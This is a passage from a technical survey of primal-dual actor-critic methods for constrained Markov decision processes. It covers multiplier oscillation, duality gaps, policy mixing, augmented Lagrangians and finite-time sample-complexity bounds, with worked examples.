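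θ ← θ + η_θ(w_q − λw_ϱ).

Separate critics help the timescale argument because a new λ only changes how the actor combines two estimates that remain correct, whereas RCPO's single critic has to relearn its values whenever λ changes. The theorem for separate critics shows that the gradient is unbiased if both critics minimise their squared errors, but it does not cover the joint convergence of critics, actor and multiplier.

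One experiment used three slot-machine arms and a fixed λ. The arm with the highest mean reward, 4, could produce large losses, unlike another arm with mean 3. The risk-averse policies settled on the safer arm after about 5,000 samples, while an earlier Monte Carlo method had used 10,000 samples for each gradient estimate. In a portfolio problem with limits between 0 and 1, looser limits produced higher average returns but more downside risk and worse extreme losses. A third task, on how much wealth to invest and consume over time, showed the same trade-off, and the algorithm found a feasible policy at every limit tested.

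## What the limit point guarantees, and when the policy fails to settle

The conclusions of convergence proofs for constrained actor-critic methods range from a small gradient of L to a local saddle point. Tessler and colleagues aim for a local saddle point with RCPO but do not prove that it reaches one. Most users want a stronger guarantee, that the method finds the best policy satisfying the constraints.

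### Four properties of a limit point

The table lists four properties that a limit (θ,λ) may have and what is enough to secure each.

| Property | Definition | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary in θ | ∇_θL = 0 | The actor converges inside its projection set, with an unbiased critic |
| Local saddle point | θ locally maximises L, and λ minimises L | The actor converges to a local maximum of L, and the multiplier converges below its cap |
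| Feasible | J_C ≤ α | The policy and the multiplier both converge, with λ below its cap |
| Optimal | No policy within the limit has a higher return | A saddle point at which θ maximises L over all policies |

A local saddle point is at least locally optimal. If θ′ is a nearby policy within the limit, then

J_R(θ′) ≤ L(θ′,λ) ≤ L(θ,λ) = J_R(θ).

The first inequality holds because θ′ respects the limit, and the second because θ locally maximises L. The equality follows from complementary slackness, since λ minimises L at θ. If θ maximises L over all policies, the same argument covers every θ′ that respects the limit, so θ is optimal.

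A locally optimal policy can still be poor. For example, a robot trained to walk may learn to stand still instead, which causes no motor wear. If standing still is a local maximum of the reward, this policy and λ = 0 form a feasible local saddle point.

Feasibility places the weakest requirement on the actor. The policy must converge, but its limit may even be a minimum of L. The basic two-timescale theorem guarantees convergence by assuming a unique, Lipschitz best response. Without that assumption, the multiplier can converge while the policy does not.

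### A multiplier that converges while the policy jumps

Suppose the actor in the two-action example is always at its best response, which jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 at λ = 1. Starting from zero, λ rises at rate 0.7 until it passes 1, then falls at rate 0.3 until the policy switches back to p = 1. With a constant η_λ of 0.1, λ eventually stays within 0.07 of 1, and p equals 1 in three steps out of ten. With shrinking steps, λ converges to 1, but p keeps jumping between 0 and 1 and never equals 0.3, so the final policy either has a cost more than three times the limit or earns no reward.

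The long-run averages are nevertheless right. As long as λ stays below its cap, each update raises λ by at least η_λ(J_C − α). Adding up K updates with a constant step size gives

average of (J_C − α) ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/(η_λK),

which goes to zero if λ stays bounded. For the reward, let B be a bound on |J_C − α|. Squaring the update gives

λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2η_λλ_k(J_C − α) + η_λ²B².

A best response satisfies J_R − λ_k(J_C − α) = d(λ_k) ≥ P*. If λ starts at zero, combining the two inequalities and averaging gives

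average of J_R ≥ P* − η_λB²/2.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove the same bound for sampled trajectories, along with long-run feasibility with probability one. They stress that these results do not justify stopping the algorithm at some step and claiming that the current policy is close to optimal.

An actor that moves gradually has the same problem. With a natural-gradient actor and p = 1/(1 + e^{−x}), x moves at speed 1 − λ. If the ratio ε = η_λ/η_θ is fixed, (x, λ) circles the solution endlessly in the limit of small steps. If ε shrinks slowly, separating the timescales further, small swings in λ shrink like ε^{1/4}, but the swings in x, and therefore in the policy, grow like ε^{−1/4}. With η_θ = n^{−0.8} and η_λ = n^{−1}, every millionfold increase in n halves the swings in λ and doubles those in x, until projection stops the growth.

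### Why this is typical of constrained problems

Almost every finite CMDP with a binding limit behaves like the two-action example. We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its cost J_C on the horizontal axis and its return J_R on the vertical axis. Both are linear in the occupation measure ρ(s,a), which is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. The possible occupation measures form a convex set whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The plotted points therefore fill a convex polygon whose corners also correspond to deterministic policies.

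For a fixed λ, maximising J_R − λJ_C means pushing a line of slope λ upwards until it last touches the polygon. It touches at a single corner unless it is parallel to an edge. The constraint limit is a vertical line at J_C = α. Since there are finitely many corners, this line normally crosses the upper boundary of the polygon partway along an edge, and λ* is the slope of that edge. Both ends of the edge are best responses at λ*, one within the limit and one above it, and the optimal policy has to randomise.

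Calvo-Fullana and colleagues demonstrate this with a monitoring problem in which an agent moves between a centre and two regions. From the centre it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much time as possible in the centre. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal.

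The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ are the rewards per step in the two regions, and the reward in the centre is 1. If both multipliers are below 1, the best response returns to the centre at every opportunity. If the larger one is above 1, the best response stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy is a best response. So no choice of multipliers singles out the optimal policy.

Their primal-dual run of 400,000 rollouts used an actor step size ten times the multiplier's. The policy kept switching, although its long-run average met the requirements. It also switched late. In one case, λ₁ passed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy didn't change until about rollout 390,000 because the actor had to relearn its best response. Meanwhile, the multiplier kept growing, which made the temporary violations larger.

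### A zero duality gap is a statement about values

The proof by Paternain and colleagues that CMDPs have no duality gap also uses occupation measures. Because the set of occupation measures is convex, mixing those of two policies that are optimal for different cost limits gives the occupation measure of a single policy. That policy's return and cost are weighted averages of those of the original two. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which together with Slater's condition implies a zero gap.

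Paternain and colleagues then show that dual descent brings d(λ) close to P*, and describe this as convergence of primal-dual algorithms to the optimal solution. Two years later, the same four researchers wrote in the paper on the monitoring problem that dual methods do not generally converge to optimal policies. The statements are compatible if the first refers only to the optimal value. In the two-action example, d(0.99) is 0.307, within 0.007 of P*, but the best response at that multiplier is p = 1. The theorem also assumes that the inner solver comes within a fixed error of the global maximum of L for every λ, which policy gradients do not guarantee.

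For a parametrised class, the bound on the gap is (B_R + λ_εB_C)ε/(1 − γ). Here ε is the largest total error in the action probabilities in any state, B_R and B_C bound the reward and cost per step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. If γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, and B_R, B_C and λ_ε all equal 1, the bound is 2, while returns can reach 100. In the bridge-crossing experiment, coarser groupings of states produced larger gaps, and with very coarse groupings the agent couldn't learn a successful policy. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policy networks output only a mean and perhaps a variance, and so cannot approximate every policy.

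The zero-gap theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers the worst case over a range of transition probabilities and gives an example with a positive gap. The best response in that example also switches between two deterministic policies at a threshold value of λ. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

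### The set-valued two-timescale theorem

Selvan and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Stochastic recursive inclusion in two timescales*, prove a version of Borkar's theorem that allows best responses to jump. Both drifts may be sets, as in a differential inclusion. These sets must be convex and compact, grow at most linearly, and be upper semicontinuous. This last condition means that if points z_n converge to z, and directions chosen from their sets converge to v, then v belongs to the set at z. The conditions on step sizes, noise and boundedness are essentially Borkar's, but the assumptions about equilibria are weaker:

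- For every fixed y, the fast inclusion has a stable, globally attracting set A(y), which need not be a single point. This set grows at most linearly with y and is upper semicontinuous in y, so it may jump.
- Let G(y) be the smallest closed convex set that contains every slow drift g(x,y) with x in A(y). The inclusion dy/dt ∈ G(y) has a stable, globally attracting set A₀.

With probability one, every limit point (x,y) of the iterates then has y in A₀ and x in A(y). The set G(y) must be convex because x can visit many points of A(y) before y moves noticeably, so y moves in an average of the corresponding directions. An earlier theorem by Perkins and Leslie (2012) required either that A(y) be a single point or that A(y) and the set of slow drifts both be convex.

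The new theorem covers the two-action example with p kept between 0 and 1. The drift of λ is 0.7 when λ is below 1 and −0.3 when it is above 1. At λ = 1, every p is a best response, so the drift can be any number from −0.3 to 0.7, including zero. The theorem therefore shows that λ converges to 1, but it tells us nothing about p beyond the bounds already imposed.

Selvan and Bhatnagar apply the theorem to minimising a convex quadratic function under linear constraints, and find that the multiplier converges to a solution of the dual problem. They conclude from strong duality (a zero duality gap) that the iterates also converge to a solution of the original problem. Strong duality alone does not imply this, because it fixes only the value of the Lagrangian. In the two-action example, that value is 0.3 at λ = 1 for every p, including the infeasible p = 1.

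The quadratic problem avoids this difficulty. If its Lagrangian has a minimum for every multiplier, the constraints cannot change along any direction in which the quadratic is flat. All minimisers for a given multiplier then have the same constraint values, so all are feasible at the optimal multiplier. This doesn't carry over to CMDPs, where the two ends of an edge of the polygon have different costs.

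### An optimum that repels the actor

So far, the optimal policy has been one of the best responses at λ*, but in a restricted policy class it may not be a best response to any multiplier. Suppose that the agent makes two decisions and must take the risky action with the same probability p in both. It receives a reward of 1 only if it takes the risky action both times, and each risky action has a cost of 1/2. Then J_R = p² and J_C = p. With the cost limit at 0.3, the best policy in the class is p = 0.3, which has a return of 0.09.

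The Lagrangian is now p² − λ(p − 0.3). At λ = 0.6 its slope in p is 2p − 0.6, so p = 0.3 is stationary. But the Lagrangian is convex in p, so this point is a minimum, and the actor moves away from it on either side. If the multiplier moves ε times as fast as the actor, the equations are dp/dt = 2p − λ and dλ/dt = ε(p − 0.3). Their Jacobian has trace 2 and determinant ε, so the optimum is unstable for every positive ε, however widely the timescales are separated.

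With a slow multiplier, the run goes through long cycles instead. The actor climbs to p = 1 and stays there until λ passes 2, because p = 1 remains a local maximum of L until then. The actor then drops to p = 0 and stays there until λ falls almost to zero, when a little exploration lets it climb again. So λ doesn't converge either, and the set-valued theorem guarantees only that λ's limit points lie between 0 and 2.

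These cycles are easy to miss. With η_λ = 1/n, the fall from 2 to 0 takes about 6.7 units of time on the multiplier's timescale, so a fall that begins at step 1,000 ends near step 790,000. Throughout, the policy looks converged and feasible but receives no reward.

This problem also has a duality gap. The dual function is the same as in the original example, with a minimum of 0.3, but the best feasible return in the class is 0.09. A policy that remembers its first action can close the gap. It takes the risky action first with probability 0.3 and then repeats its first choice, for a return of 0.3 at a cost of 0.3. The zero-gap theorem allows such policies, but this class excludes them.

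### Mixing past policies

Since the averages are correct, one remedy is to store the policy from every step and draw one at random for each episode. In the cycling example, this mixture uses p = 1 in 30% of episodes and earns 0.3 on average. Lu and colleagues object that it requires storing every policy and that the constraint holds only on average over the draws. A user who draws once and deploys that policy permanently has a 30% chance of getting one that exceeds the limit in every episode.

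Averaging the network parameters is not a substitute. If x is 5 for three tenths of the run and −5 for the rest, its average is −2, which gives p = 0.12 instead of 0.3.

Averaging action probabilities can fail too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose an average policy that has the same long-run behaviour as the switching one, but only if the agent draws one policy for the whole rollout instead of a new one for each action. In the monitoring problem, suppose the agent returns to the centre at every opportunity in 2/3 of rollouts and settles in each of the two regions in 1/6. This mixture meets both requirements exactly. If the policy for each region leaves the other region at once, averaging the three policies' action probabilities gives a 1/6 chance of staying in a region, and the agent spends only 27% of its time in each. Weighting each policy by how often it visits a region raises the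 chance of staying to the optimal 1/2, but visit frequencies are hard to estimate in large problems.

### Feeding the multiplier to the policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prefer to make switching part of the policy. They train a policy π(a|s,λ) on many sampled values of λ, so that it learns the best response to each. After training, the multiplier update keeps running while the agent acts. Apart from the projection at zero, λ is then proportional to the accumulated violation, so the policy can use it to track how far behind the requirement it is. The policy can switch immediately, without relearning anything.

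The method was tested on a larger monitoring task, in which an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. In 100 runs of 200,000 steps, every trajectory met all four requirements. The method has to learn a family of policies and keep measuring costs after deployment. It also guarantees only that the long-run average stays within the limit, so it is unsuitable when a single short episode must do so.

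Other methods add the accumulated cost to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) makes the reward depend on a Huber potential of this total, a function that is quadratic near zero and linear further out. The potential changes by a bounded amount at each step, which the paper's bounds on lost reward and constraint violation require. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues sets the reward to minus infinity once the total passes the budget, to enforce the limit in every episode.

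### Making the best response unique

An entropy bonus of weight τ removes the jump, but it also changes the problem, lowering the return by at most τ ln A/(1 − γ) with A actions. For four actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is 139τ, so guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires a τ of at most about 0.007. A τ this small makes the best response very sensitive to λ. For a single constraint, Lu and colleagues bound the rate at which its cost changes with λ by 1/(τ(1 − γ)³), which is about 1.4 × 10⁸ here. The basic version of their theorem allows multiplier steps no larger than the inverse of this bound, about 7 × 10⁻⁹. These are worst-case figures, but they show why a small bonus requires a slow multiplier.

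Their faster version also adds μλ²/2 to the dual function, which changes the multiplier update to

λ ← (1 − η_λμ)λ + η_λ(J_C − α),

followed by projection. Errors from inaccurate best responses then fade instead of accumulating. In return, the multiplier comes to rest at J_C = α + μλ, slightly above the limit. With μ = 0.01, the two-action example settles at a cost of about 0.31.

One policy step per multiplier step is enough in this version, because λ moves so little that the previous policy is still close to the new best response. After an accurate first solve, taking K policy steps per multiplier step gives a bound of order 1/ε^{2+3/2^K} on the number of gradient evaluations. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2, and 2.375 for K = 3. Without the accurate first solve, the bound for K = 1 is of order 1/ε⁵.

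Regularisation can replace timescale separation. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei et al., 2023) gives a method that updates the policy and multiplier on a single timescale, with an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier. It also gives an optimistic method that omits these terms and uses the last two gradients to predict the next. Both methods converge to an optimal policy.

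The entropy bonus has to be large when L is strongly convex in the policy. In the example with reward p², the bonus makes p = 0.3 a local maximum only if τ is above 0.42.

### Augmented Lagrangians

Instead of penalising the policy for being deterministic, an augmented Lagrangian penalises the squared violation. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use the function

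L_β(θ,λ) = J_R − (β/2) max(0, J_C − α + λ/β)² + λ²/(2β), with β > 0.

Near the limit, L_β equals L − (β/2)(J_C − α)² if λ is positive. In the original two-action example, L is the same for every p at λ = 1, but L_β has a unique maximum at p = 0.3 for any positive β. With reward p², the quadratic term changes the curvature at p = 0.3 from 2 to 2 − β. When λ = 0.6 and β is above 2, the optimum that repelled the actor becomes the global maximum of L_β.

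The penalised reward now depends on the policy's own cost, because the weight on c is max(0, λ + β(J_C − α)), which changes with the policy. Standard policy-gradient proofs and the Bellman equation assume a fixed reward, so they do not apply directly. An implementation can still estimate the reward and cost values separately and combine them using the current weight. A very large β makes the optimisation ill-conditioned.

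The multiplier moves by (β/2)(J_C − α) per update but never falls by more than half, which prevents it from collapsing when the cost is well below α. The convergence proof assumes that the algorithm solves the policy problem to increasing accuracy before each multiplier update, which reintroduces the inner loop. In a small grid world, the method converged smoothly while a standard primal-dual method oscillated. On continuous control tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, it performed about as well as two established methods, a Lagrangian version of PPO and constrained policy optimisation.

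### Guarantees for the final policy

Last-iterate results apply to the policy at the end of training instead of a mixture. In their October 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues compare their rates with earlier ones, including those of Ying and colleagues (2022) and Müller and colleagues (2024). For finite state and action sets, the table shows how many policy-gradient evaluations are needed, up to constant and logarithmic factors, to come within ε of optimal in both reward and constraint.

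| Method | Evaluations | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, accelerated dual descent | 1/ε² | Inner loop, coverage |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | One constraint, coverage, restricted action probabilities |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | ln(1/ε) | One constraint, coverage, constants that may be unbounded |
| Müller and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε¹⁰ | Finite horizon |
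| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | Inner loop, coverage |
| Lu and colleagues, entropy and dual regularisation | 1/ε^3.5 | Accurate first solve |
| Lu and colleagues, the same with an inner loop | 1/ε² | Inner loop |

Coverage means every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. A walking robot that always starts upright violates this condition, so removing the condition matters more in practice than some of the differences in rate. The optimistic method's logarithmic rate looks best, but its constant factors may be enormous.

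The rates in the table also assume exact gradients, or a solver that reaches the required accuracy, so they are not sample counts. For log-linear policies, the 2026 rates for single policy steps and for the augmented Lagrangian hold only if the features are very accurate. The approximation error must be at most of order ε⁴ with entropy and dual regularisation, and at most of order ε¹⁶ with the augmented Lagrangian. For ε = 0.1 and constants of 1, these limits are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁶. Neither analysis covers a neural-network actor that learns together with its critic, and the augmented Lagrangian paper lists actor-critic methods as future work.

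## How many samples the separated rates cost

Iteration counts for methods with exact gradients leave out the samples needed to estimate those gradients. The two-timescale theorem describes only the limit of each run, so it doesn't give a sample count either, and its conclusion holds however many early steps make no progress. A finite-time bound limits the expected error after T samples, so we can use it to calculate how many samples are enough for a given accuracy. It also shows how much of the error comes from each step size. But because the expected error is an average over runs, the bound does not imply that any single run converges.

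Panda and Bhatnagar derived such a bound in 2023 for the three-rate actor-critic with long-run average costs and a linear critic. At update t, the step sizes are proportional to (1+t)^−ω for the critic, (1+t)^−σ for the actor and (1+t)^−β for the multiplier, with 0 < ω < σ < β ≤ 1. Each update uses one new sample. The theorem bounds the smallest expected value of |∇_θL|² up to step T. We can't tell which iterate attains this minimum, but the proof bounds the average over almost the whole run, so an iterate drawn at random from that part of the run satisfies the same bound in expectation.

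### Where the errors come from

The critic's two main errors are sampling noise and lag. An estimate that moves a fraction η_v of the way toward each noisy measurement has a variance proportional to η_v, so the mean squared error from noise is of order t^−ω. Lag arises because the critic's target v*(θ,λ) moves whenever the actor moves. If the target moves by η_θ per step and the critic closes a fraction η_v of the gap, the gap settles at η_θ/η_v, and its square is of order t^−2(σ−ω). The multiplier also moves the target, but more slowly than the actor does, so it doesn't change this order.

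For the actor, the proof starts from the smoothness of L. An actor step raises L by about η_θ|∇_θL|², apart from noise and critic error, so

|∇_θL|² ≈ [L(θ_{t+1},λ_t) − L(θ_t,λ_t)]/η_θ + errors.

If λ were fixed, the increases in L would add up to a bounded total, because L itself is bounded. Dividing by the step size and averaging over t steps would leave an error of order t^−(1−σ). But each multiplier step lowers L by about η_λ(J_C − α)², and the actor can then climb the same height again. The two effects balance when

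|∇_θL|² = (η_λ/η_θ)(J_C − α)².

The proof replaces the violation with its largest possible value, which gives an error of order t^−(β−σ).

Successive samples also depend on each other. Panda and Bhatnagar compare the actual trajectory with an imaginary one on which the policy stopped changing τ steps earlier. The two have nearly the same distribution because the actor moves little in τ steps. The imaginary trajectory also approaches its long-run distribution geometrically fast. A τ of order log t is therefore enough, and dependence between samples adds only logarithmic factors.

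| Source of error | Order, without logarithms |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise in the critic | t^−ω |
| Critic lagging behind the actor | t^−2(σ−ω) |
| Multiplier moving under the actor | t^−(β−σ) |
| Starting error of the critic | t^−(1−ω) |
| Starting error of the actor | t^−(1−σ) |
| Noise in the actor's steps | t^−σ |
| Limited critic features | Does not shrink |

### Choosing the exponents

The slowest-shrinking term determines the rate. Suppose the first three terms all shrink like t^−m. Then ω = m, σ = ω + m/2 and β = σ + m, so β = 2.5m. Since β is at most 1, the best value is m = 0.4, which gives ω = 0.4, σ = 0.6 and β = 1. The remaining terms are no larger. Reducing |∇_θL|² to ε plus the error from the critic's features therefore takes on the order of ε^−2.5 samples.

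This exponent applies to the squared gradient, so halving ε takes 5.7 times as many samples, and halving the gradient itself takes 32 times as many. For a gradient of 0.01, ε is 0.0001, and the formula gives ten billion samples with all constants equal to 1. Including the omitted factor ln t in the critic's noise term raises the number to about 6 × 10¹³.

Panda and Bhatnagar say that *A finite-time analysis of two time-scale actor-critic methods* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) obtained the same order for an unconstrained actor-critic with two rates. They conclude that adding constraints and a third rate does not affect the sample complexity. This is because, as the table shows, the multiplier's error with β = 1 is of order t^−(1−σ), the same order as the actor's starting error, which is present even without a constraint. The constraint therefore increases the constants but adds no slower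 term.

The best exponents violate the Robbins–Monro condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum. With ω = 0.4, the squared critic steps are t^−0.8, and their sum is infinite. Almost-sure convergence results that assume this condition, such as Borkar's theorem, therefore do not cover this schedule. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the run may still converge, but the finite-time bound does not prove that it will. If we require both the almost-sure guarantee and the finite-time bound, ω must be above 0.5, which leaves less than 0.5 for the two gaps. The best split then gives a rate just short of t^−1/3.

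| Exponents (ω, σ, β) | Slowest term | Samples | Squared steps summable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 1 | t^−0.4 | ε^−2.5 | No |
| Just above 0.5, 0.67, 1 | About t^−0.33 | About ε^−3 | Yes |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1 | t^−0.2 | ε^−5 | Yes |

With ε = 0.01 and constants of 1, the three rows give 100,000, one million and ten billion samples. The evenly spaced exponents in the last row are a poor choice for a finite run, though they look natural for the asymptotic theorem, because the bound includes the multiplier's gap to the first power and the critic's gap squared.

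The proof has a small flaw at the recommended β = 1, where one intermediate constant, 1/(1−β), is infinite. The sum it multiplies grows only like ln t, so the result still holds. The version with a natural-gradient actor has the same stated order but a more serious problem, because it relies on an assumption, shared with the 2025 critic-actor method, that can hold only for a policy with one parameter. The proof for the ordinary actor doesn't use this assumption.

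### A small gradient does not mean a small violation

The bound covers only the gradient in θ and does not limit J_C − α. The proof requires only that λ stay between 0 and its cap and change by at most a constant times η_λ per step. It does not use the direction in which λ moves, so the same bound would hold if λ fell whenever the cost was too high. The bound would improve if λ never moved, because the error from its movement would disappear.

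Panda and Bhatnagar minimise a cost, but their printed actor step has a plus sign, presumably a misprint, which makes high-cost actions more probable. The proof uses the same sign and shows that the algorithm increases the cost. Its conclusion about the gradient is still correct, since climbing a bounded smooth function also leads to small gradients, but a small gradient does not show that the cost is low. Panda and Bhatnagar explain that they give no bound on the distance from the optimum because the problem can have many local minima within the constraint set.

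A slow multiplier λ can leave the violation large for a long time. Steps of 1/(1+t) add up to about 14.4 over the first million updates, so a constant violation of 0.1 raises λ by only about 1.4. Raising λ by another 1 takes until about update 22 billion, because each further unit multiplies the number of updates by e^{1/0.1}, or about 22,000. Half of the increase over the first million updates also comes too early, in the first 750, when the actor and critic have learned almost nothing.

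Suppose the risky action in the two-action example earns 100 instead of 1. The correct multiplier is then 100. The actor goes to p ≈ 1, where the violation is 0.7, and after a million updates λ has reached at most 10. Getting to 100 would take about 6 × 10⁶¹ updates. The gradient is tiny throughout, because a policy that almost always takes the risky action barely changes when its parameter does. A larger constant in front of the multiplier's step solves the problem here, but choosing that constant requires some idea of the size of λ*.

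The earlier bound on the average violation, obtained by adding up the multiplier's updates, also holds for shrinking steps if each violation is weighted by its step size. If the multiplier stays below its cap for a million updates, the weighted average is at most λ_T/14.4, apart from estimation error, where 14.4 is the sum of the step sizes. This is 0.07 if λ_T = 1. The bound shrinks only as 1/ln T, and the average gives most of its weight to early policies. Setting β = 0.9 raises the sum to about 30 but worsens the best gradient rate from ε^−2.5 to about ε^−2.8.

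### Three Safety-Gym tasks

Panda and Bhatnagar tested the ordinary and natural actor-critics on three Safety-Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot must reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. The limit on average cost was 0.1. For comparison, they added a multiplier to a deep Q-network, which learns action values and has no separate actor. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| Task | Actor-critic: reward, cost | Natural actor-critic: reward, cost | Deep Q-network: reward |
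|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | −0.0015, 0.038 | −0.00012, 0.049 | −0.0003 |
| CarGoal | −0.01, 0.0195 | −0.009, 0.047 | −0.014 |
| PointPush | −0.0012, 0.028 | −0.0008, 0.0295 | −0.0008 |

All three methods met the limit on every task. The paper ranks the natural actor-critic first on every task and the ordinary one second on two tasks. But by these averages, the ordinary actor-critic came last on two tasks and the natural one tied with the Q-network on PointPush. No difference in reward between two methods exceeds the larger of their standard errors, so the experiments don't establish a ranking.

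These results are also a weak test of the multiplier. Every cost in the table is below half the limit, so λ is either zero or still falling, and it has not had to settle at a positive value that holds the cost at the limit. The rewards are all slightly negative, and since these tasks reward progress toward a goal, the policies probably made little progress.

### Bounds on reward and violation

*Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2021) bounds the constraint violation and the loss of reward relative to the best feasible policy, which are the quantities a user cares about. The analysis covers discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, with the policy and the critic stored as tables. The algorithm has no inner loop and takes one sample per update from a single trajectory. To keep visiting every action, it follows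 the actor's policy with probability 1 − ξ and otherwise acts at random.

The step sizes are constant during a run and depend on its planned length K. The critic's step size is K^−1/2, and the actor and the multiplier both have step size K^−5/6. The exploration probability ξ is of order K^−1/6. With these choices, the average loss of reward and the average violation are both of order K^−1/6, up to a logarithmic factor, so reaching an accuracy of δ takes on the order of δ^−6 samples. If the constants are 1, that is a million samples for δ = 0.1 and 10¹² for δ = 0.01.

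Most of this cost comes from learning the critic online. With an exact critic, the same proof gives a rate of 1/√K, or δ^−2 iterations. With a learned one, the bound includes terms of order

ξ, √(η_v/ξ) and η_θ/(ξη_v).

Less exploration reduces the first term but increases the second and third, because the critic rarely sees some actions. The third term is the critic's lag behind the actor, which has a larger effect when some actions are rarely tried. The actor adds a fourth term, 1/(Kη_θ), so it can't be arbitrarily slow. With the chosen exponents, all four terms are of order K^(−1/6).

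The multiplier adds only the terms η_λ and 1/(Kη_λ) to the bound. The product Kη_λ is the multiplier's total movement per unit of violation, so this bound, unlike one on the gradient, gets worse if the multiplier hardly moves. Any η_λ between K^−5/6 and K^−1/6 gives the same overall rate. The multiplier is faster than the actor in most of that range, and faster than the critic in part of it. The critic can tolerate this because it keeps separate tables for the reward and each constraint, and the correct values in those tables do not depend on λ.

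The theorem's violation bound appears to be too strong as printed. It takes the positive part of each policy's violation before averaging, so slack in one policy could not offset a violation in another. When the actor and multiplier circle the solution, as they do in the two-action example with a natural gradient, the violation averages to zero over the run, but its positive part does not. The rate is therefore safest read as a bound on the average violation, which lets slack offset violations.

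In a grid world with three unsafe bridges, Zeng and colleagues compared their method with a batch version that used five separate trajectories to update the critic before each actor step. The batch version needed fewer iterations but more samples.

In *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) obtain a much better rate for parametrised policies and long-run averages. After T samples, the average loss of reward and the average violation are both of order 1/√T, plus errors from the critic's features and the policy class, which don't shrink as T grows. The 1/√T rate matches the known lower bound for unconstrained problems. The violation is an average, so slack can offset excess cost.

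Their algorithm uses nested loops. Before each joint update of the policy and multiplier, one inner loop fits the critic from scratch and another estimates the natural gradient. Each inner loop runs for H steps, where H is roughly the square of the mixing time (the number of steps the chain needs to get close to its long-run distribution). H depends on T only through logarithmic factors, so the number of policy updates is nearly proportional to T. The actor and multiplier both use step sizes of T^−1/2.

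Such short inner loops would normally leave too much bias, because consecutive samples are correlated. Xu and colleagues reduce the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo. The estimator draws a number j with probability 2^−j and collects 2^j consecutive samples. It subtracts the average over the first half from the average over all of them, multiplies the difference by 2^j, and adds the result to the estimate from one sample. The factor 2^j cancels the probability 2^−j in expectation, so the estimator has the same expected value as an average over the longest permitted run of samples. With a maximum of 1,024 samples, it has the bias of a 1,024-sample average but uses about ten samples per estimate.

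If the mixing time is unknown, H has to grow like T^a for some small a. The rate becomes T^−(0.5−a), and T must be at least on the order of the mixing time raised to the power 2/a. With a mixing time of 10 and a = 0.1, that is 10²⁰ samples. The Fisher matrix must also stay above a fixed positive level. The usual tabular softmax policy fails this condition because adding the same number to every parameter in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

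### Whether the rate needs the separation

The exponents in these results are not directly comparable because ε measures the squared gradient norm and δ measures the loss of return. In a finite unconstrained problem with suitable exploration, the loss of return is at most a constant times the gradient norm. A squared gradient norm of order δ² therefore guarantees a loss of order δ, and ε^−2.5 becomes δ^−5, close to the δ^−6 of Zeng and colleagues. This conversion applies only to the Lagrangian at the current λ and does not bound the constraint violation.

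| Work | Quantity bounded | Step sizes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda and Bhatnagar | Squared gradient of L in θ | Three rates | ε^−2.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, unconstrained | Squared gradient of the return | Two rates | ε^−2.5 |
| Chen and Zhao, unconstrained | Squared gradient of the return | One rate | ε^−2 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Average loss of reward and violation | Fast critic, actor and multiplier equal | δ^−6 |
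| Xu and colleagues | Average loss of reward and violation | Inner loops, actor and multiplier equal | δ^−2 |

Separating the critic's step sizes from the actor's seems to increase the number of samples needed. Panda and Bhatnagar report that, in Chen and Zhao's *Finite-time analysis of single-timescale actor-critic*, an actor and critic with step sizes of the same order reach a squared gradient of ε in about ε^−2 samples. At ε = 0.01, this is 10,000 samples, compared with 100,000 for separated step sizes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

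In the three-rate proof, the actor's movement is a disturbance of fixed size η_θ, so the critic's lag can be reduced only by making η_θ/η_v tend to zero. But the actor's average movement is η_θ times the sum of the gradient and the critic error, so the actor slows down as the gradient shrinks, and the lag shrinks too. A small enough constant ratio can then be enough, provided that the errors the actor and critic updates pass to each other keep shrinking. The multiplier slows down in the same way only if the constraint violation shrinks, so a constrained version of this argument has to control the violation too.

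Among the constrained results, the method of Xu and colleagues comes closest to a single timescale, and they describe it that way, although it keeps an inner loop for the critic. Their proof shows why an accurate critic is unnecessary. The bound includes the bias of the estimated gradient unscaled, but multiplies its variance by the actor's step size. A noisy critic is therefore good enough if its errors average out over the actor's many small steps. Three-rate proofs instead drive the critic's whole squared error to zero.

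Neither constrained result with equal actor and multiplier steps guarantees that the final policy is good, because both bound only averages over the run.

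## How far apart the rates must be when their ratio is fixed

Practical runs usually keep η_λ and η_θ constant, so the ratio r = η_λ/η_θ never tends to zero and the two-timescale theorem does not apply. We can instead study the effect of a particular ratio by linearising the actor and multiplier updates near a saddle point. This section assumes that the critic is exact and that λ* lies strictly between zero and its cap.

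### A saddle point as a damped oscillator

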